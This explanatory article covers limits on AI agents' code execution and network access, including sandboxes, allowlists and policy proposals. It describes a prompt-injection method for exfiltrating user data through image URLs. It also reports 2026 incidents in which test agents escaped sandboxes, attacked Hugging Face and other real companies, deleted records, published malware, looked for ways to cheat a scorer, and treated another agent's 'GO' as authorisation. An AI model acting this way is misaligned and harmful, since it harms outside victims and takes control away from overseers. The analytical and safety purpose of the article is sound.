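# Restricting AI systems from running code they write and from reaching arbitrary internet addresses

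## How an AI model comes to run code and reach the internet

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are each built around one. The first chatbots of this kind did little more than answer typed questions. Current products connect the model to other software, which lets it run programs it has just written, fetch web pages and send data to other computers. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to remove or limit the model's ability to run code, its access to the internet, or both. Their proposals range from outright bans to short lists of permitted websites, and a good reason for restricting one ability may not apply to the other.

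An AI model cannot run code or reach the internet by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for software developers, the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces text, and other software reads that text and acts on it.

### One request, step by step

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example in which a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Suppose the user lives in Paris.

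The user's message goes to the runtime, the software around the model that receives the model's requests and decides whether and how to carry them out. Some researchers call it the harness (e.g. Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *Externalization in LLM Agents*). The runtime assembles a list of messages containing standing instructions, the user's words, perhaps some notes from earlier sessions, and a description of every available tool. A tool is an operation that the runtime can carry out, and its description gives its name, purpose and arguments. The standard example in OpenAI's *Function calling* is `get_weather`, which takes a location.

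The runtime sends this list to the model. The model still returns text, but in a fixed format that gives the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris". This text is a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. Nothing has happened outside the conversation yet, and no request has gone to any weather service.

The runtime then reads the name and the argument, finds the matching piece of ordinary program code and runs it. That code sends a request to the weather service's endpoint, a network address that accepts requests, such as a website or a programming interface. This request is an example of egress, the engineering term for traffic that leaves a system for an outside network. When the forecast returns, the runtime adds it to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model.

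The model's next output is another tool call, to create the spreadsheet. The runtime carries it out, adds the result to the list and sends the list to the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary sentence telling the user that the file is ready, or when the runtime reaches its maximum number of rounds. An agent is an AI model in such a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results until the task ends. Pirch and colleagues use a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

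Most calls to Claude's tools go to the developer's own application, which runs the code and returns the result. Anthropic also offers versions of web search, page fetching and code execution that run on its own servers, where a single request from the developer may trigger several searches or program runs before an answer comes back. Anyone drafting a limit has to know which arrangement it is meant for, because the developer can refuse an individual call in the first case and the model's provider can in the second.

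### Withholding a tool

Since every action passes through the runtime, the runtime can withhold either power, most simply by leaving out the tool. A model without `get_weather` could still print the text of a `get_weather` call, but the runtime would not carry it out. OpenAI's sample code for handling calls, for example, raises an error for any tool name it does not recognise. Removing the tool for running code stops the system from executing code, but the model could still write a Python program as plain text, which a person could copy and run.

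The alternative, which is much weaker, is to leave the tool in place and rely on training or instructions to keep the model from misusing it. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a prohibition trained into a model holds only with some probability, which depends on the input and its context. In their example, a guard correctly refuses 99% of the time, and an attacker can look for inputs that fall in the other 1%. Written instructions are no more reliable. As Pirch and colleagues explain, the files that tell an agent how to behave are suggestions to the model, and later text in the same conversation can override them.

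Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what each program on a computer may access. They compare the model to an untrusted user. The comparison is useful, but it overstates how secure some existing runtimes are. The researchers examined four widely used open-source agents and found that several of the protections failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities. Unlike an instruction to the model, a limit in the runtime can be enforced, but its reliability depends on the runtime's code and settings.

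### Fixed tools and interpreters

`get_weather` is a fixed tool. A developer wrote its code in advance, and the model supplies only the arguments. One version in OpenAI's guide takes two of them, a location and a unit that must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit, and a strict setting holds the model's output to that form. There is not much that a model can do with such a tool except ask about the wrong city. (There is a little: the location can be any string of text, and whatever the model puts there may travel to the weather service.)

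An interpreter is a program that runs whatever source code it is given. Python has one, and so does Bash, the language of typed commands on many computers. A runtime that passes the model's text to an interpreter lets the model do anything that a program in that environment could do. The model can build a spreadsheet, average temperatures and draw a chart without anyone having foreseen those steps, but it can also delete a folder or read passwords stored in a nearby file.

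Pirch and colleagues count running a shell command as one tool among others, alongside sending an e-mail or querying a calendar. That is correct in form, since it has a name and takes an argument, but the argument is itself a program. A rule that counts an agent's tools, or requires developers to list them, would therefore reveal very little about what the agent can do unless it also distinguished the tools that accept code.

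The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running program can read, change and contact. Anthropic's code execution tool runs Bash commands in a sandboxed container on the company's servers. The container has no internet access, so the model can use only the software libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can instead restrict commands to the files and internet domains that the user permits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* specifies that the operating system enforces these limits on every command and its child processes. Covering child processes matters because a program can start other programs, which a check of the original command alone would miss.

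Under least privilege, an old principle in security engineering, the boundary should be tight enough that a program gets only the access its current task needs. For the Paris errand, that would be one weather service to read from and one file to write to. Christodorescu and colleagues give a similar example on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. A user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser.

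If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes. This makes the principle hard to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can settle the permissions before release, and an outsider can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, so a person or some software has to derive the permissions from a request in ordinary language, possibly after the agent has already read text written by strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. Most of the settings that companies offer today are coarser, such as a switch for the network, a list of domains, or a list of folders.

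### What a web request carries

Much of the argument over network limits depends on what a request like the one for the forecast contains. MDN's *A typical HTTP session*, a page from a reference site for web developers, describes the parts. The first line gives the method, a verb such as GET or POST, and the path of the document. Headers follow, with the name of the host and details such as the preferred language. An optional block of content comes last. A GET request should only retrieve something, while a POST request sends data, such as a completed contact form.

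Many services also require credentials, often a secret key in one of the headers, as in the sample requests in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The server uses the key to identify which account a request belongs to. An agent that holds the key can therefore do things at that endpoint that someone without it could not, such as spending money or changing records.

An agent that is allowed to fetch data but not send it can still send a message in the address it requests. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that limits an agent to the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. This blocks POST, the usual way of sending data, but does not restrict the address. The server receives the whole address, including anything added to the end, and servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

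Suppose the forecast page contains a line of text, too faint for a person to notice, with instructions to load an image from another website and add the user's street address to the end of the image's web address. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model serves the attacker. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the text of the web page together. All four of the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied mix trusted and untrusted text like this. If the model complies, the runtime sends an ordinary GET request for the image, and the attacker reads the street address in the log of the other website's server. The result is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes this kind of leak and adds that the user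 may never notice it, since images can load in the background.

The method is also a poor guide in the other direction, because a request that uses POST may only be fetching data. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, the chip maker's network rules for AI agents, lets an agent download code from the hosting site GitHub but not upload any. Part of the download requires POST, so a rule that allowed only GET would break it. NVIDIA's rule instead names the host, the methods, the paths and the one program that may use them. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a request that carries content much as POST does but is classed as "safe", meaning that it is not supposed to change anything on the server. A law or contract that permitted "read-only requests" would arguably permit this one.

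The other approach is to limit destinations with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. Allowlists work differently across products. OpenAI's hosted agent sessions accept between 1 and 100 exact host names, while Anthropic's fetch tool takes a domain and includes all of its subdomains. Defaults vary even within one company. OpenAI's hosted shell starts with no outbound access, but its hosted agent sessions normally start with unrestricted outbound access. Allowing only trusted sites does not fully prevent access to untrusted ones because, as OpenAI notes, a trusted site may redirect a request to an untrusted one.

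Anthropic's fetch tool is also limited to addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results, so the model cannot leak private data by adding it to the end of a new address. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and suggests turning the tool off where exfiltration is a concern.

### The code limit and the network limit

A code limit is a rule on what software an AI system may write and then run. A network limit is a rule on which internet addresses it may contact and what it may send there.

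An agent may be able to run code but not reach the internet, or the reverse. Anthropic's container runs whatever program the model writes but has no internet access. An agent whose only tool is `get_weather` contacts one service and runs no code of its own. An agent with both abilities can use each to get around limits on the other.

A few lines of Python can open a network connection, and restrictions on a separate fetch tool do not prevent this unless the sandbox also blocks the connection. Anthropic has closed one gap of this kind by making its fetch tool refuse addresses that come from the code execution tool, since a program could otherwise build an address that the model is not allowed to build itself. Anthropic also warns that an agent that can alter system files could plant a back door in them and regain a network connection that its developer had cut off.

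A model with network access can download new code. All three entries in the sample allowlist for OpenAI's hosted shell are places to download software. Two belong to the public collection of Python packages, and the third is GitHub. A limit that covered only code the model had written would not apply to programs it had downloaded. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, can install "skills", which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offer more than a million skills.

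Even an agent with no interpreter takes in something like code when it reads a web page. Christodorescu and colleagues compare the instructions an agent picks up as it works to dynamic code loading, in which a running program brings in new code from outside. The comparison is loose, because a model, unlike an interpreter, may ignore what it reads. Still, strictly limiting the code an agent can run, without limiting its network access, leaves strangers a way to change what it does next.

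Companies also sell the two abilities together. A version of Anthropic's fetch tool from February 2026 lets the model write and run code that filters a page before the model reads it. Developers who want to use that version without code execution have to change a setting.

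## What the proposals would forbid

A rule that an AI system may not "write its own code" could forbid any of four activities. The first is drafting, in which the model writes a program and a person decides whether to run it. The second is execution, in which an agent writes a program during a task and the runtime runs it immediately, for instance to average a week of temperatures. The third is self-modification, in which an agent changes its own tools or runtime, for instance by editing the file that lists its permitted websites. The fourth is succession, in which an AI system writes the software that trains the next model.

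A ban on drafting would end the ordinary use of coding assistants, whereas a ban on self-modification would barely affect them. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives self-modification a category of its own, shared only with self-replication. A system belongs there if it "modifies its own components and structure" or can copy itself without human help. Adaptability is a separate property, which requires only that earlier inputs change later outputs. An agent that remembers its user's preference for Celsius is adaptable, while one that rewrites its weather tool has modified itself. (An agent that edits its own standing instructions falls somewhere in between.)

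### Five levels of agent

The best-known proposal for something like a code limit is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four researchers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does next, and illustrates each level with a line of simplified code.

| Level | What the model decides | Example code | Who is in control |
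|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Human decides how functions work; system decides when |
| Tool call | How a function runs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Human decides what functions do; system decides how |
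| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and with which step | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Human decides what functions exist; system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to create and execute | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

On this scale, a single request to `get_weather` is a tool call. A system that repeats the request in a loop until a spreadsheet is finished is a multi-step agent. If the system also runs Python code that the model writes, it counts as fully autonomous, even if the program is ten lines long and the user asked for exactly that program. Writing code without running it would not put a system at this top level, and a system can reach the level without modifying itself or creating a successor.

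The argument against the top level is that risk rises as people give up control. Mitchell and colleagues gathered descriptions of agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted the claims under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each is affected as the model makes more decisions. An inaccurate model that makes a single tool call may pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one error leads to another, and in a fully autonomous agent there is no limit to the errors. Steps that look safe individually may also combine into something harmful, or the agent may devise a process that bypasses a safeguard.

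The researchers' argument is conceptual, and they did not run agents at different levels of autonomy and count the failures. Their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" also fits poorly with their own list of benefits that can grow with autonomy, such as assistance, efficiency and relevance.

Their security argument applies most directly to code. Below the top level, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes new code can cause breaches its developers did not foresee. The general point is sound, but the example is poor, because developers can also block communication for an agent that writes code, as Anthropic does with its container.

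In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits that qualifier. Without it, every product with a code execution tool is fully autonomous and nobody should have built it. Under the introduction's definition, a developer may let an agent write any program inside a sandbox, provided the developer set the sandbox's limits beforehand.

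The introduction's version is probably the intended one, because Mitchell and colleagues later object to "complete freedom for code creation and execution" and ask for methods to verify that agents cannot override constraints set by humans. On that reading, they propose banning only the running of unconfined code, and a company could comply by using a good sandbox. They do not specify how tight the constraints must be. Even a sandbox with unrestricted internet access is a predefined constraint, although a weak one.

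The paper ends with a nuclear false alarm in which American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people found the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The episode is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of grave decisions, but it gives little support for stopping AI systems from running code they write, because the false alarm did not depend on a computer writing its own programs.

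Some researchers who want full autonomy hope it would help explain human intelligence or make up for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work that people can, to be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over AGI.

### Other meanings of "fully autonomous"

A legislator who copied the phrase "fully autonomous" into a bill would leave its meaning open to dispute, because proposals use it differently. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) has a title almost identical to that of Mitchell and colleagues' paper but would forbid something else. It takes three levels of autonomy from a 1990 scheme for intelligent control systems: achieving objectives that people have set, adapting to changes in the system's surroundings, and developing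 objectives of its own. The paper defines a fully autonomous system as one that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues' table would class an agent that writes and runs a program to fill in somebody's spreadsheet as fully autonomous. Adewumi and colleagues would not, because a person set the agent's objective. A system that cannot run code could still break their rule if it picked its own goals and pursued them by e-mail. They demand human oversight, which does not directly support a limit on either running code or network access. They explicitly accept autonomous AI under such oversight, but they reject any expiry date for the rule because some of their arguments do not depend on how mature the technology is.

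*Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of systems that need no human involvement, but products that write and run new code have been on sale for some time.

### Boxes and don't-do lists

Proposals to restrict AI's access to the world are older than any of these products. Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopedia, describes two early ones. An AI box is an isolated computer with no internet connection and very narrow channels in and out, perhaps text only. An oracle only answers questions, in the extreme case with a single yes or no. Even in theory, boxing could at best supplement giving a superintelligent system goals compatible with human survival.

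*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard objection to confining an AI, which is that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless. Once people let it affect the world, even by advising one trusted person, they have given it a means of doing harm. If that person follows its instructions to build machines she doesn't understand, the AI is acting through her.

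This objection is about systems so much more intelligent than people that nobody could check their inventions. It has less force against limits on current agents. A user can check a weather spreadsheet, and an agent without internet access can still average the temperatures in it. The writers also observe that AI companies no longer attempt anything like a box. The companies connect their models to the internet and let them run arbitrary code, sometimes with restrictions that regularly fail.

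In *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) listed four precautions in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*: "Don't teach it to code", "Don't connect it to the internet", don't give it a public API (a programming interface through which outside developers can use the model), and don't start an arms race. He offered them as a summary of "conventional past wisdom" on how to avoid an intelligence explosion, though people often quote them as his own rules. He added that the industry had broken all of them.

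Tegmark's rule would keep AI systems from learning to code, because coding "facilitates recursive self-improvement". The danger he has in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until human intelligence is far behind. His rule is the broadest code limit anyone has proposed. It would forbid even a model that only drafts code, such as one that suggests a single line of Python to a human programmer.

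Tegmark's reason for the internet rule also differs from the usual case for limiting network access. He argues that a powerful AI should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and should not learn how to manipulate them or gain power. This concern is mainly about what a model learns from the internet, so an allowlist that stopped an agent from sending data to strangers would not address it if the model had already been trained on a large collection of web pages.

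In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the government to define unacceptable behaviours. He did not ask for a ban on coding or internet access. He named self-replication and breaking into other computers as the behaviours that matter most for technical safety. A provider whose system did either would have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might pay a fine. Providers would also need a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it if they detected, for example, self-replication.

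In his testimony, Russell suggested a limit on code that would apply to computers in general. Today's machines run any program not known to be malicious, and he suggested replacing them with machines that run only programs known to be safe. At first the hardware might only check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer. An agent could then not run a program it had just written until an authorised producer had signed it. Later, each program would carry its own proof of safety, which the hardware could check efficiently. At that stage an agent could run any program it could prove safe, no matter who wrote it.

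Anthony Aguirre would forbid some kinds of AI development. In a note to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he lists systems that replicate themselves and evolve, systems designed to escape an enclosure, and systems that can improve themselves autonomously. These bans cover self-modification and succession, and would leave ordinary code execution legal. For systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, he relies mainly on strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm without anyone having to prove fault. Developers could avoid this liability by showing, among other options, that a system is weak, narrow or passive. They could presumably make a good case that a model without tools is passive.

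### Regulating an agent's authority

Gleb Tsipursky, writing for Common Dreams in 2026, argues that the law should govern what an agent has permission to do, regardless of its measured intelligence. He was responding to a bill in Congress against AI that surpasses human performance, and to the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which employs Mitchell and her colleagues. In his view, legislators can decide whether a system may hold credentials, run code or use a network without first agreeing on whether it counts as superintelligent.

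Tsipursky would not ban any of these, but he wants stricter controls on systems with more authority. Software that summarises a memo would face light rules. An agent that can log in to a company's live systems, run code, make purchases or contact outside systems on its own would need an isolated environment, limited credentials, activity logs, rate limits, a reliable means of shutdown and human approval for high-impact actions. Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI for a living, argues that such rules would speed adoption by making people trust the products.

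His main argument for rules of this kind is that a system's authority is easier to observe than its intelligence. Whether it can execute code or reach a protected database is a yes-or-no question. This is right up to a point, because a company that could dispute a benchmark score for years could not plausibly deny that its agent has a Bash tool.

Still, a list of yes-or-no permissions does not fully describe an agent's authority, since even permission to fetch pages lets it send data out. The Hugging Face attack also fits his argument poorly, because by his own account the agents recognised that it was outside their assigned scope. An agent may be able to do more than a company has authorised on paper, and a regulator who read only the permissions would miss the difference.

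### Comparing the rules

The proposals vary in whom they bind and in how easily anyone outside the company could catch a breach.

| Proposal | Forbidden act | Who is bound | Exceptions | Could an outsider observe a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Building agents that write and run code beyond predefined constraints | Developers | Code within the constraints | Only with access to the runtime and its settings |
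| Adewumi and colleagues | Letting AI develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight | Developers and operators, by implication | Autonomous AI under such oversight | Hardly, though company records might show that oversight was missing |
| Tegmark's list, on code | Teaching powerful AI to code | Developers | None | Yes, by asking the model for a program |
| Tegmark's list, on the internet | Connecting powerful AI to the internet | Developers | The minimum of learning needed to help people | For a public product, often, by asking it to open a page on the tester's own server |
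| Russell, on behaviour | Self-replication and breaking into computers | Providers | None | A break-in, often, because the victim may notice; copying, less often |
| Russell, on hardware | Running software without a signature or a proof of safety | Makers and users of computers | Signed or proven software | Yes, by trying to run an unsigned program |
| Aguirre | Developing AI that replicates itself, is designed to escape or improves itself autonomously | Developers | None in the note | Not before release, without access to the laboratory |
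| Tsipursky | Giving an agent broad authority without matching controls | Companies that build or use agents | Lighter rules for agents with little authority | An inspector could read the permissions, but the public could not |

The rule against teaching AI to code is among the easiest to check, but it would also prevent more useful work than any other. Rules that allow useful work depend on a boundary inside the company's own software, which outsiders cannot see.

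### Code, networks and red lines

Campaigners often call for "red lines", limits that an AI system must never cross. Members of a World Economic Forum council, including Russell, set out criteria for a good red line in the forum's *AI red lines*. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, meaning that it does severe harm and offends widely shared norms. The rule should apply in the same way across contexts, countries and times. Compliance should also be difficult enough to improve safety engineering, so a simple filter on the model's output would not suffice.

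A flat ban on executing code meets the first criterion reasonably well, once the drafters have chosen which of the four activities they mean. It fails the second because it would cover acts that nobody considers outrageous, such as drawing a chart in Python. It also fails the third, because the same program may be harmless in a sealed container and dangerous on a hospital's live systems. A flat ban on internet access has the same problem, since it would forbid harmless acts such as fetching a weather forecast.

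Adding "beyond predefined constraints" makes it easier to see the banned behavior as unacceptable, because an agent that runs code outside its operator's limits has plainly done something wrong. But the rule is unclear unless someone writes the constraints down, and if each company writes its own, the rule will vary between companies. Legislators could fix this by setting minimum constraints, such as allowing outbound connections only to addresses on an allowlist, though the result would look more like a technical safety standard than a red line.

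None of the council's nine sample red lines covers code execution or network access. The list does include bans on self-replication and on breaking into computer systems, though listing a rule does not mean recommending it. The ban on breaking in does well on all the criteria. The ban on self-replication is less clear than it looks, because an agent that starts a second session of the same model to share the work has arguably copied itself.

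L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a similar division in *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*. He would reserve absolute rules for conduct that is always forbidden, such as evading human oversight, and leave conduct that is objectionable only in some cases to the human supervisor. His example of the second kind is collaboration between AI systems, but running code and opening web pages fit the description equally well.

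Code and network limits are better understood as precautions against crossing a red line than as red lines themselves. For example, a sandbox without outbound connections makes an AI system less likely to break into other computers, which is the harm a red line would ban. The council allows for such measures, since it wants design requirements and built-in safeguards before release as well as penalties afterwards. A network limit shouldn't be dismissed because it fails as a red line. A speed limit would also fail as one, since driving at 60 miles an hour is fine on a motorway.

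### Limits on models or on deployments

If the danger depends on where a program runs and what it can reach, it makes sense to put the limit on the deployment, the particular product or installation in which someone uses a model. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, supports this by distinguishing autonomy from agency, which Mitchell and colleagues do not do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, and divides it into five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It defines agency as the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools.

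An agent that works through thousands of sums in the background, unsupervised and with only a calculator, has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before continuing has more agency and less autonomy. A capable model can work in either arrangement. The essay's main claim is therefore that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, and does not increase automatically as models improve.

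On this view, code and network limits restrict agency, and a rule requiring human approval restricts autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' top level combines the two. An agent might write programs that the user has to approve before they run. The model still creates new code, but the user can reject any of it, so it is hard to see why the system should count as being in control. A ban on models that can write code would forbid this arrangement along with the dangerous ones, while a rule on how models are deployed could permit it.

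The usual reply is that someone else can add the access later. Russell gave an early example in his testimony. OpenAI had released GPT-4 as a language model, and an outside project called Auto-GPT turned it into a system that planned and carried out many steps without waiting for a person. If Anyone Builds It observes that smaller actors habitually connect new models to every tool they can find, as soon as they can. Aguirre warns that a capability is extremely hard to withdraw once it has spread.

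A rule that binds only the company that trained the model would leave a serious gap. If the model runs on that company's servers, each request includes a description of the tools the model can use, so the company could refuse requests that include a code interpreter. But a developer can leave the interpreter out of the description, ask for a Python program as ordinary text, and have other software run it automatically. To the company, this looks like a request to draft code. Tegmark's rule against a public API would close the gap, but it would also end most of the business of selling access to models.

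Even that would not help with a model that anyone can download, because no provider stands between the user and the model. The reply does not make a ban on models workable either, unless the ban covers the ability to code, since any model that can write a program can be connected to something that runs it. Limits on deployments can bind companies that a regulator can find and inspect, but they will do little about a person with a downloaded model and a home computer. Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so he turned to hardware that refuses to run unproven programs, a change he admits would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users".

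## Why code and network access are thought dangerous

Most proposals to limit AI agents depend on an argument about open-ended action. The argument begins with fixed tools such as `get_weather`. An agent using such a tool can do only what the tool's code allows, whatever text the model produces, so the developer can list the possible misuses in advance.

An AI agent with a code interpreter isn't limited to actions its developers reviewed in advance, because they can't review a program before it is written. What the agent can do then depends on its environment, including any flaws in the sandbox.

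Network access affects who gets hurt and whether anyone can undo the damage. If a program wrecks every file in a sealed sandbox, the developer can start a new one, but nobody can take back a leaked password or a message sent to a stranger. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model published a malicious software package on a public site. The site removed the package after roughly an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it.

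The argument has two weaknesses. First, some fixed tools barely limit what an agent can do. An agent that can send e-mail to any address can harm strangers without writing code. Second, a good sandbox limits what self-written code can do. The danger of such code is therefore a reason either to forbid it or to confine it, and confinement, if it holds, preserves much more useful work. Several incidents in 2026 illustrate how confinement can fail.

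### Four routes to harm

An agent that could do harm still has to come to do it somehow, and the likely ways call for different precautions.

The simplest danger is that an agent makes a mistake. For example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of spreadsheets, and it deletes the wrong folder. This can happen without an attacker and without the agent intending to exceed its instructions.

The attacker in a prompt injection may itself be an agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something close to this during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. One agent had paused because its instructions did not cover running code on an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

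An agent overreaches when it pursues its assigned task by means that nobody approved. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish too literally.

When people talk about an AI getting loose, they usually mean that it deliberately leaves its sandbox, or starts a copy of itself on another computer, in order to keep running or gain power. The law professor Peter Salib summarises the standard reasoning in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An unplugged system can no longer make paper clips or do anything else, so a capable system has a reason to avoid being unplugged even if it does not value its own survival.

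An agent that breaks out of a sandbox does not necessarily belong in this last group. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of theirs to pass a test, so their escape counts as overreach. The distinction matters because an overreaching agent may well stop when someone ends the task or clearly forbids the next move, while an agent trying to survive would have a reason to carry on.

| Route | Would a code limit interrupt it? | Would a network limit interrupt it? |
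|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Partly. It prevents errors that need a new program, but the agent can still misuse a permitted tool | Partly. It protects outsiders, but not the user's own files |
| Prompt injection | Partly. The attacker cannot run programs through the agent, but can still misdirect its fixed tools | Partly. It can block the attacker's server, but hidden instructions may sit on a permitted site |
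| Overreach | Often. It removes most improvised methods | Yes for harm to outsiders, as long as the boundary holds |
| Escape or self-copying | Usually, since breaking out or starting a copy normally takes code | It blocks copying to outside computers, but not to others on the same internal network |

Neither limit does much about an agent that misuses a tool it is meant to have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

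In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must retrieve secret text, the "flag", to prove that it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off safeguards it applies to its products. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no route to the open internet.

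The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The researchers estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

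The sandboxes had one opening, an internal service from which agents could install software packages. Agents used it to leave notes for one another. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and gained access to the company's systems between July 11 and 13.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19, but OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

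The incident started with tasks that the agents could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. It had also trained the model behind most of the attack to be highly persistent, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI names the agents' search for solutions online as a primary cause of the attack on Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mostly looking for clues about the automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym, and their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the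 attack did not earn the agents any extra points.

The attack was a clear case of overreach. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside the task's scope and carried on anyway. Others refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

OpenAI staff also missed chances to stop it. In late May, an internal team saw agents posting notes and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but, according to OpenAI, saw no need to stop the run.

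### Claude's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic reported three breaches of outside organisations in July and a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. In each prompt, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The breaches involved seven runs, each by an agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours.

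The most damaging incident began as a mistake. The exercise had a fictional target company whose name matched a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued.

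Claude Mythos 5 made the malicious package. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money to pay for the number, and eventually found an e-mail provider that required less to sign up. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the company's database, though it had never targeted that company.

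An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not reach its assigned one, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise. In the fourth breach, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. In the three breaches it reported then, no model copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape.

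### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Over four days in late July 2026, it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

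Scientific American reports that agents sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate other AI coding systems. They also left accounts and materials that later agents could use. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

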